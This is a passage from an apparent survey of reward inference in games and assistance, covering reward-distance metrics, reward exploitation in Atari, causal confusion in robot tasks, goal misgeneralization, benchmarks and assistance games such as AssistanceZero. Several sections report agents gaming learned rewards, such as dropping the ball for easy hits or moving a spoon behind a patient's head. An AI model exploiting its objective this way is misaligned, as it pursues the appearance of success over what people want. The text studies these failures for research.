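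EPIC's averages include moves that cannot happen, such as jumps across the map. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that such moves test a learned reward on inputs unlike its training data, where its values are inaccurate. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses moves that are closer to being possible.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, start from the principle that two rewards are equivalent in a particular game if they rank every policy the same way. Their STARC distances (standardised reward comparison) remove one more harmless difference. If an action has several possible results, a reward can move payments between them without affecting any policy's value, as long as the action's average payment stays the same. One version removes this and shaping together:

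$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is drawn from the action's real results, and $V^\pi$ is the value of any fixed policy, such as random play. The method then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size and measures the distance between them. A small distance guarantees that choosing a policy because it scores higher under the learned reward can lose only a little true reward, while a large distance guarantees that at least one such choice loses a lot. EPIC offers neither guarantee when the loss is measured relative to the range of true returns possible in that game.

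In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random games, the correlation between the distance separating two rewards and the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimating STARC in a game too large to list in full is less reliable. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the exact distance is 0. The estimated distance to the reversed reward was 1.71, so the estimates still correctly ranked the shaped copy as closer to the true reward.

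A STARC distance also applies to only one set of rules. In the game with red and green buttons, a bonus for pressing red and a bonus for entering room L are equivalent until someone swaps the buttons. The distance between them is zero in the original game and larger after the swap. To test whether a learned reward transfers to a new game, the researcher has to compute the distance with that game's transitions.

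*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses the lack of data for most moves. A grid of 100 cells has at least 10,000 conceivable moves, but a player who moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. With movement restricted like this, EPIC was hardly better than a plain correlation at recognising equivalent rewards, while the paper's own distance, SRRD, did much better.

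They also used these distances to identify which agent's play a reward had been learned from, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. With rewards that AIRL had learned from Montezuma's Revenge, SRRD identified the right agent 72.3% of the time, EPIC 71.4% and plain correlation 68.2%. This is evidence that AIRL learns similar rewards from the same agent's play, but those rewards could all contain the same error.

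### Exploiting the reward

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest demonstration in video games of agents exploiting errors in a learned reward. The experiments used nine games with the on-screen score covered. An expert game tester recorded three to nine playthroughs of each game, and the agent first learned to copy these recordings.

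The agent then practised, and an annotator compared pairs of clips of its play, each about 1.7 seconds long. A network learned a reward from these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, the agent trained on that reward, and the annotator compared new clips. The annotator made up to 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps. In most runs, the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher true score. For the results below, the team also labelled clips from the demonstrations as better than clips of the agent's early play.

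| Game | Demonstrator's average | Agent, learned reward | Agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

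The method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and beat the demonstrator's average score in Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Agents trained on the true reward are a harsh benchmark, because they received a reward at every step, while the preference comparisons covered less than 1% of the other agents' play. Preference comparisons also give little information about the size of a difference, so a choice between 10 and 11 points has the same result as a choice between 10 and 100. This contributed to the poor result in Seaquest, where the agent never learned to bring divers to the surface.

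Human annotators did about as well as the program in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. The annotators also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers, which did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge.

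For the retraining test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it. Although the new agent had the complete reward from the start, it did not do significantly better than the original in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The learned reward it collected kept rising while its true score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the network overvalued.

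If the learned reward rises while the true score falls, that is the sign of exploitation. In the original runs, the annotator saw this behaviour soon after it appeared and marked it as worse, which corrected the network. The scores in the table therefore depended on continual correction. Checking the learned reward on recorded play would not have given enough warning, because in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge, rewards learned from the program's answers matched the true score reasonably well on the original agents' play.

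More recent work suggests that a repaired reward can keep working when new agents are trained on it, at least for a while. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained new agents on repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The agents performed nearly optimally in all three. But the glucose agent got worse when it trained for much longer than agents had during the repair. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is sensible in practice, but a more efficient learner might find the remaining errors within that limit. Retraining results should therefore include the length of training and the true score throughout, not just its peak.

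### Relying on the wrong cues

Exploitation is what happens during training. The cause is often that the reward depends on something that merely accompanied good play in the data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that an ordinary accuracy test can miss this completely. They learned rewards from 52,326 error-free comparisons in three simulated robot tasks, then trained agents on them:

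| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned reward collected by each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% | 45 and 3 |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% | 17 and 10 |

In the last column, the first value in each row is for the agent trained on the learned reward. This agent collected more learned reward than the successful agent in every task, so the failures came from the learned rewards, not the training.

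In the feeding task, almost every recorded spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. The two measures match while the spoon is in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

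Tien and colleagues then looked for what makes such errors more likely. Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward helped a great deal in the reaching task. When the reward network lacked a relevant input, information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. An agent given the true reward and the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time.

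Errors in the comparisons also did harm without lowering the learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons. Rewards learned from noisy comparisons were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean ones when EPIC was measured on the training data, but further from it when EPIC was measured on the situations that the trained agents reached. Reported distances should therefore cover those situations too. The team tried penalizing the agent for leaving the training data, but performance got worse.

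A network trained directly on the true reward can still rely on the wrong cue. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a network trained this way on a grid game closely matched the true rewards on the original data. The researchers then used saliency maps, which show which parts of the input affect the output most, and found that the network relied on a different rule. In an altered version of the game, an agent maximizing the network's reward would go to an object that destroys the goal.

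*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026), a benchmark for imitation learning, shows a similar gap between prediction and play. It is based on Klask, a table game in which each player moves a peg with a magnet under the board to knock a ball into the other's goal. As the recordings grew from 80,000 to 5 million steps, cloned policies predicted an expert program's moves better, with the share of variance explained rising from 0.44 to 0.67. However, the policies' results in play did not improve, staying about 0.015 goals per game short of the expert's.

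Sohm and colleagues also examined a GAIL discriminator whose accuracy of 55–60% had looked healthy during training. When they changed only the distance between peg and ball, its output rose steadily as the peg got closer, so it had learned a sensible feature of expert play. But the output ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the agent drifted to the centre of the board and played passively. The expert never commanded speeds above 0.2 metres per second, while the learner was allowed 1.0 and used that maximum on almost every step. The discriminator may simply have learned to recognise slow commands, which would be another wrong cue.

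### Pursuing the wrong goal in new levels

A new agent can fail even when the reward is perfect. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the true reward of CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and then moved the coin. The agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but often went past the coin to the end. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the agents as having confused running to the right with getting the coin. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

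An agent with this failure plays competently but heads for the wrong place. These agents crossed the level easily, whereas an agent that had lost its skills in the new level would have bumped into walls or died.

Tien and colleagues point out that this differs from their own result, in which the reward itself was wrong. The difference matters when testing an inferred reward. Suppose a new agent trains on a frozen reward in levels with the coin on the right, then misses a coin on the left. The reward may be for reaching the right-hand end, or it may be for getting the coin and the agent has learned the wrong lesson from it. The researcher can check by applying the frozen reward to recordings of both outcomes, or by letting the agent practise on that reward with the coin on the left. If the agent still runs to the right after enough practice, the reward is probably wrong.

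*Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) offers a more controlled test on new levels. Its benchmark, Labyrinth, generates mazes and guarantees that no test maze appears in training. The researcher can move the walls while keeping the start and goal in place, or the reverse. The program also provides the best move from every cell. Other versions add a key and a door, or ice that ends the game.

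They trained six imitation methods on 100 mazes of five by five cells and tested them on 100 others. The table gives success rates for three of them, and for cloning with longer training and a larger network:

| Method | Training mazes | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 37% | 2% |
| GAIL | 61% | 3% |
| SQIL | 4% | 0% |
| Cloning, ten times as much training | 100% | 34% |
| Cloning, also with a larger network | 100% | 53% |

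Much of the apparent failure to generalise was therefore due to undertraining, and the comparison is weak evidence about which method generalises best. The remaining gap is large for such small mazes. GAIL and SQIL could practise only in the training mazes, so these results test their policies. A test of an inferred reward would also train a new agent with that reward in the test mazes.

### What the benchmarks measure

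No single benchmark covers all of these failures:

| Benchmark | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | True score in varied games played from the screen | Transfer, since training and test usually use the same game |
| Procgen | True score in generated levels that the agent has not practised | Goals other than the score |
| DERAIL and seals | Whether a method copes with specific known difficulties | The scale of a real game and the habits of human players |
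| BASALT | Human judgement of tasks without a programmed score | Whether the agent's reward is right |
| Labyrinth | Success in mazes kept out of training | Large games and complicated goals |
| KlaskTron-IL | Play against an opponent, with a route to a physical robot | Play from images, and the game's full rules |

The older control tasks often used alongside Atari are easier to pass than they look, because an agent can match the demonstrator without knowing the goal. Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one successful attempt at Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and replayed the same keypresses from 100 new starting positions. The average score was −104.9, better than the −110 that counts as solving the task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, copying the expert's action from the most similar recorded situation scored 3,530, compared with 3,536 for the expert.

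Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, makes memorising levels harder because a program generates them. The standard set-up trains agents on a few hundred levels and tests them on others. Researchers studying reward inference can likewise restrict the demonstrations to a few levels. But if the coin is in the same place in every level, adding more levels does not help distinguish a reward for getting the coin from a reward for reaching that place.

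DERAIL (2020) is a set of very small tasks that each test one difficulty. In one, the agent can choose a safe path or a risky shortcut, as in Gleave and Toyer's example. Others test whether a method can distinguish the goal from staying alive or ending the game quickly. The related suite seals includes versions of common robot tasks in which every attempt lasts equally long, so a method cannot gain from rewards that are always positive or always negative. Failure on one of these tasks points to a particular fault, but success is only weak evidence that a method will work on a full game.

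BASALT, the Minecraft contest, has no true score. Human judges watch recordings of two players attempting the same task and decide which did better, and a rating system turns their choices into a ranking. Judges can detect qualities that no programmed score covers, but using them costs more, and the ranking depends on which players they compare. The team that won in 2021 combined learned components with hand-written rules, so an agent can rank high without having inferred a goal.

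KlaskTron-IL adds an opponent and a physical game. Its robot costs under $2,500 to build, and the recordings include 27 minutes of human play on it. Sohm and colleagues ran a cloned policy on the robot without further training. Against the same person, the policy engaged the ball 31% less often than the expert program and was slower to return after losing it, consistent with the simulation results. They have not tried the GAIL policy on the robot or retrained an agent on GAIL's frozen reward. The expert program wins only 10% of games against a recreational player, so matching it is a modest target.

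### Judging a claim that a method recovered a reward

A reader of a published result can check the following:

1. Did the researchers freeze the reward and train new agents from scratch, over several runs?
2. How long did those agents train, and did their true score hold up as the learned reward rose?
3. What did agents score with the true reward, and with a trivial one such as a point for every step survived?
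4. Does the learned reward rank good play above the play of agents trained on it?
5. Did the test change the game in a way that would separate the claimed goal from its likeliest rivals?
6. If the evidence is a distance or a correlation, does it cover the situations that newly trained agents reach?
7. Could the reward network see the score, or any other cue that would not be there in a new game?
8. Was the demonstrator really playing for the score used to judge the result?

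## Using an inferred goal to help a player

Suppose a cook is walking to fetch the last onion for a pot. If a partner copies the cook and fetches an onion too, the two end up with a spare onion and still have no clean dish. The partner can also go wrong by adopting the cook's inferred reward as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee. The robot can infer that the person wants coffee, but it should bring the person a cup rather than try to get coffee for itself.

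To help a player, an agent needs to infer the player's goal, identify which useful tasks it can do itself, and determine when the inferred goal is certain enough to start.

### Predicting how the partner will play

Even a helper that knows the goal can fail if it misjudges how its partner will act. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll and colleagues trained some *Overcooked* agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and others with a model that imitated human players. A second imitation model, trained on different recordings, stood in for the human partner in tests. The self-play agents scored very well with their own copies, but with the stand-in they struggled to match an agent that only imitated human play. The agents trained with the imitation model did better than both.

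The self-play agents had learned habits that people don't share. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen they expected everyone to walk in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Wrong predictions like these are often harmless against an opponent, whose mistakes help the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistakes hurt both players.

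A study with 60 people showed the same pattern more weakly. The agent trained with the human model beat the self-play agents in three of five kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the stand-in could not do. The human model was also poor in two of the kitchens. A planning program that relied on a slightly wrong model of its partner did even worse, because it got stuck in loops.

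None of these agents had to work out the goal. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, the partner kept adding onions to the tomato cook's soup, and the mixed soups were worth nothing. The paper's remedy is to train the helper with simulated partners who have varied preferences, including a preference for tomatoes.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe helping as a game for two players who share a reward that only one of them knows. They called it cooperative IRL, and most later work calls it an assistance game. It has the situations, transitions and discount factor of an ordinary decision process, a set of actions for the human and another for the assistant, and a set $\Theta$ of possible goals. The game begins by drawing an opening situation and a goal $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know. The human sees $\theta$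 and the assistant doesn't. Both then try to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\, \theta)\Big]$$

where $a^H_t$ is the human's action and $a^R_t$ the assistant's. Because the assistant earns exactly what the human earns, it gains by finding out what $\theta$ is, and the human gains by showing it. Nobody has to program either behaviour separately.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the assistant can play its part perfectly by tracking only the current situation and the probability of each goal. This makes the problem easier than most games with hidden information, though it is still very hard. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything. Their method does not assume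 that the human is rational.

Inferring a reward before acting on it is a special case in which the human first demonstrates and the assistant then works alone. The assistant's best policy is to maximise the reward averaged over its beliefs. Most IRL methods assume that the human plays as well as possible while demonstrating, but an example from the same paper shows why a sensible human might not.

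In one example, a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1 - \theta$, and makes two items. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, the person slightly prefers staples, so they would make two staples if they considered only the value of their own items. A robot that assumes the person chose the most valuable pair, and that began with all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely, infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It makes 90 staples, which are worth $0.51 \times 90 = 45.9$ to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

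In simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly chosen rewards, robots also learned more from demonstrations chosen to teach than from expert ones. The expert went straight to the best place and stayed there, while the teacher visited every good area. The teacher was a program that knew how the robot learned, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way. But it suggests that players who know a helper is watching may stop playing the way ordinary IRL assumes.

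### When to start helping

Suppose a helper thinks tomato soup and onion soup are equally likely goals. The cook starts walking towards the tomatoes, and each step is 1.5 times as likely if the goal is tomato soup. By Bayes' rule, each step multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after $n$ steps the probability of tomato soup is

$$p_n = \frac{1.5^n}{1.5^n + 1}$$

Helping with the right soup gains 1 point and helping with the wrong one loses 3. If the probability of helping with the right soup is $p$, the average gain from helping is $p - 3(1 - p) = 4p - 3$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 75%.

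| Steps seen | Probability of tomato soup | Average gain from helping now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −1.00 |
| 1 | 60% | −0.60 |
| 2 | 69% | −0.23 |
| 3 | 77% | +0.09 |

The helper should therefore watch at least three steps. Waiting longer may be better, since the average gain would be 0.68 after six steps in the same direction, if there is still something left to do. The helper can also fetch a dish straight away, because either soup needs one.

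The starting odds matter a great deal. If nine out of ten earlier cooks made onion soup, a helper that starts from those odds needs nine steps to reach 75%. A helper that starts from a group's typical reward, such as those Oliveira and colleagues fitted to two groups of cooks, therefore takes longer to help a player who differs from the group. The calculation also treats every step as separate evidence, which overstates the strength of the evidence if the cook is just walking around an obstacle.

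In an assistance game, waiting, watching and fetching a dish are all actions with expected returns, so the assistant can choose among them without a separate rule for how confident it must be before it helps. Those returns are hard to calculate when there are many goals.

### A building assistant for Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier work had solved games with fewer than 20. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a player and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the player sees the blueprint. Each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment.

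The blueprints come from houses that people had built in an earlier study, with separate sets for training and testing. Both players gain 1 point for each block placed or broken that brings the building closer to the blueprint, and lose 1 point for each that takes it further away. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the blueprint, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

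The team first tried and failed to train a useful assistant with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Tucker and colleagues used with AIRL. A simulated player working alone finished 71% of the house on average, and the first assistant trained with PPO contributed nothing. The team then changed the network, rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and added a training signal for correct placement. With these changes, the assistant built 7% of the house.

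Laidlaw and colleagues blame noisy feedback. The shared reward depends on both the player's and the assistant's actions, and even a sensible guess about the blueprint can be wrong. Early in training, most blocks the assistant places are wrong, so PPO trains it to place almost none. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks reduces the noise, but it also gives it an incentive to stop the player from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

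AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves, and works as follows:

1. A network reads the history of the game. It outputs promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the player's next action, and the probability of each type of block at every location in the finished house.
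2. A tree search simulates many sequences of actions. At each step it draws the player's action from the network's prediction and calculates the assistant's reward as an average over the predicted blueprints.
3. The assistant picks an action that the search explored often.
4. After a batch of simulated play, training moves the network's predictions towards the actual blueprint and the player's actual actions, and its suggested actions towards those the search preferred.

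If the network predicts a 70% chance that a location contains brick, placing a brick there gains $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points on average. At 40%, placing one loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant is better off waiting or working elsewhere.

With the same simulated player, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the player's place and break actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the team turned off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO came from better training, not extra computation during play. A version that could not remember earlier moves contributed nothing.

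### Choosing a simulated player to train with

The assistant needs far more practice than people could provide, so it trains with a simulated player, and its quality depends on that player. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the player. Two were agents trained to build quickly, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were clones, trained to imitate recorded games by five people. One clone used all 18 games, one used the half with a human assistant, and one used the half without. The other three models used piKL, which starts from a clone's predictions and runs a search that favours actions that are both human-like and productive.

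The table shows the versions trained on all 18 games. Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts the actions of people building alone.

| Simulated player | Prediction loss | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| Clone with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

The PPO player predicted people's actions worst, even though its bonus for random actions makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational, which is the usual assumption in reward inference. Assistants that had practised with the PPO and AlphaZero players also did worst when paired with the other models. The clones predicted individual actions well but built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. Adding search brought their speed close to people's with little loss of accuracy, and the best assistants were those that had practised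 with the piKL players.

### Results with simulated players and people

The team then trained an assistant with the piKL player and compared it with two assistants trained by imitation. The first had learned to predict builders' actions without seeing the blueprint, and acted when it was confident about what the player would do next. The second started from the same network and was trained further on recordings of a human expert assisting.

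| Assistant | House finished | Player's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The difference is large, but the expert recordings came from only nine games. The comparison shows that AssistanceZero makes much better use of scarce human data. It is weaker evidence of how well imitation would do with thousands of games by skilled assistants.

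Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that imitated the expert, and with a human expert. They didn't know which assistant was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

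The assistant was trained on thousands of simulated games whose blueprints resembled the test houses, and Laidlaw and colleagues had fixed the form of the reward, so only the blueprint was unknown. This removed most of the ambiguity that makes rewards hard to infer from play. The assistant could not have inferred that a player wanted to decorate the house alone, or cared more about the roof than the walls, because no goal in $\Theta$ includes such a preference.

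### Inferring goals without labels

AssistanceZero's goal predictor learned from games in which the training program knew the blueprint. Recordings of people at play rarely come with such labels. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained language models, some of which also take images, to infer goals without them. After each of the player's actions, the model lists several possible goals $m_i$ with probabilities $q_i$. Training rewards it with

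$$\sum_i q_i \big[\log P(\text{actions} \mid m_i) + \log P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

The first term in the brackets is high if the goal explains what the player did, according to a planning program or another language model. The second is high if the goal was plausible to begin with. The second term makes the model less likely to propose a goal that includes every object in the house, which would explain almost any action.

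The last sum rewards the model for spreading its probabilities across goals. After three steps in the kitchen example, the total is highest when the model gives tomato soup 77%, which matches Bayes' rule. Without that sum, the best answer would be 100% for whichever goal was most likely, even after a single step, and the helper would commit too early.

The team tested the method in a grid game, where the player wants to join two blocks of particular colours, and in a simulated household with tasks such as laying a table. A helper used the model's list of goals to decide what to fetch. The table shows how much it sped up a simulated player:

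| Model inferring the goal | Grid game | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Small models before training | −0.1% to 1.4% | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 17.7% |
| Best MindZero model | 24.5% | 19.1% |

In the grid game, the two large models changed their predictions so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked up a block in time. A helper therefore needs steady predictions as well as accurate ones. In the household task, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when MindZero could predict only one goal at a time, and to 5.2% without the reward for spreading probabilities.

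With 12 human players in the household, a 4-billion-parameter MindZero model gave a speedup of 19.7%, compared with 2.6% before training. Gemini-3-Flash reached 23.4%, but the study was too small to establish which model was better. Zhang and colleagues note that MindZero does not model what the player thinks about the helper, so it cannot treat an action as a deliberate signal to the helper.

### Reading a move as a signal

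A helper that ignores a player's signals can leave the player unable to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with two stacked blocks that need two more to complete a structure. The structure can be wide, with both new blocks at the side, or tall, with one at the side and one on top, added in either order. The player places the third block and the helper places the fourth.

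An IRL helper assumes that the player acts as if working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must place the block at the side, while someone who wants the tall one is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. If the helper starts with probability $b$ for the wide shape and sees a block at the side, its new estimate is

$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

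For $b = 0.2$ this is 33%, so the helper places the last block on top, completing the tall shape. If the player places a block on top instead, the helper adds one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever $b$ is below a third, no move by the player can produce the wide shape.

The proposed helper reasons one round further. It predicts how an IRL helper would respond to each move, then which move a player who anticipated this would choose. Such a player would start on top if they wanted the tall shape, because an IRL helper would then be certain which shape to build. The proposed helper therefore infers that a player who places a block at the side wants the wide shape. It builds what the player wants regardless of its initial belief, which is what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mean by "corrigible".

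The paper proves that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible joint play when every goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the player's reward. The result does not apply if one move is the best signal for several goals. The paper tests the method only by calculation, with no human players.

The method depends on players reasoning as the helper expects. Suppose $b = 0.2$ but players act as if alone. The IRL helper always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The new helper misreads half of the players who want the tall shape, so it is right 60% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a helper that responds more to the player's moves gives the player more control, even when its assumptions about the player are inaccurate. That helps if the pair play repeatedly and the player can learn what each move leads to, but it doesn't help someone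 who plays once.

### What learning can guarantee

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study such repeated play in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each round, the human sees a preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, then both learn the reward they earned. The two start with no common language, so each action can carry information as well as earning reward.

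There are too many pairs of policies to try them all. With ten possible preferences and six actions per player, there are $6^{10} \times 6^{6}$ pairs, or nearly 3 trillion. The paper gives efficient algorithms for both players, with an average score that approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have scored. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound on the shortfall from that level takes 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the players agree on a code in advance.

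Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63% in every such game, unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false. This is a worst-case result, and a particular game may be much easier. The positive result depends on strong assumptions. The human has to follow a learning algorithm, which real players would not do exactly, and the preferences cannot depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

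### Helping without inferring a goal

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by giving the player more options instead of guessing which one they want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) rewards a helper for increasing the player's empowerment, a measure of how much the player's actions can affect what happens. In a game without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the player can reach within a set number of steps. If moving a crate raises that number from 8 to 32, empowerment rises from 3 bits to 5. Opening a second door to the same room doesn't increase empowerment if it lets the player reach no new situations.

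They first tested this in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated player and the helper could move them. The competing helpers inferred the player's destination from their moves. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in successful attempts in brackets:

| Helper | Player trapped in a corner | Player trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
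| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every cell in the grid | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |

When the list of possible goals was short and correct, inference worked as reliably as empowerment and got the player to the goal faster. When the list was wrong or very long, the helper sometimes put a block on the player's actual destination. The player then waited beside it, which gave the helper no new evidence, so neither moved again. A helper that switched to empowerment at that point would free the destination, and Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

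They also ran a study with 20 people on Lunar Lander, the game in which Reddy and colleagues had fitted players' false beliefs. A copilot program could override the player's controls but couldn't see the landing site. Adding an approximate empowerment bonus to its training raised successful landings from 17% to 33%, mostly because the copilot kept the craft slow and stable. Both versions of the copilot were also rewarded for landing at the site, so the experiment tests empowerment only as an addition to a task reward. When the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing, because a craft in the air has more options than one on the ground.

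*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to larger games. Its method, ESR, counts only the influence that the player's current behaviour exerts, measured by how much knowing the player's action improves a prediction of later situations. One network learns to predict later situations with the player's action and another without it, and the helper's reward is the difference between their predictions. The paper tested ESR in *Overcooked* with a cloned human partner:

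| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens. But the reward-inference helper barely beat a random one in Asymmetric Advantages, was level with it in Coordination Ring and did much worse in Cramped Room, so ESR's higher scores are weak evidence against good inference. In Coordination Ring, the ESR helper waited for the player to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was almost full. The helper followed the player's lead, but one that knew the player wanted soup quickly would have filled the second pot.

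The paper also proves that high empowerment guarantees the player a certain reward on average across all goals. The proof assumes a Boltzmann-rational player who looks far ahead, a game in which every situation is reachable, and goals spread evenly over all situations. Real goals are rarely spread that evenly, and a guarantee about the average does not extend to the goal a particular player has.

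Maximising empowerment conflicts with any goal that closes off options. A Minecraft player who walls in a village reduces the number of places they can reach, so a helper that maximises empowerment has a reason to knock the wall down. The ESR paper acknowledges this problem, and that the method has not been tested with people. In games with more than two players, someone must also decide whose options count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that a helper trained to assist one player can reduce a bystander's empowerment, so that actions that once took the bystander to different places all lead to the same place.
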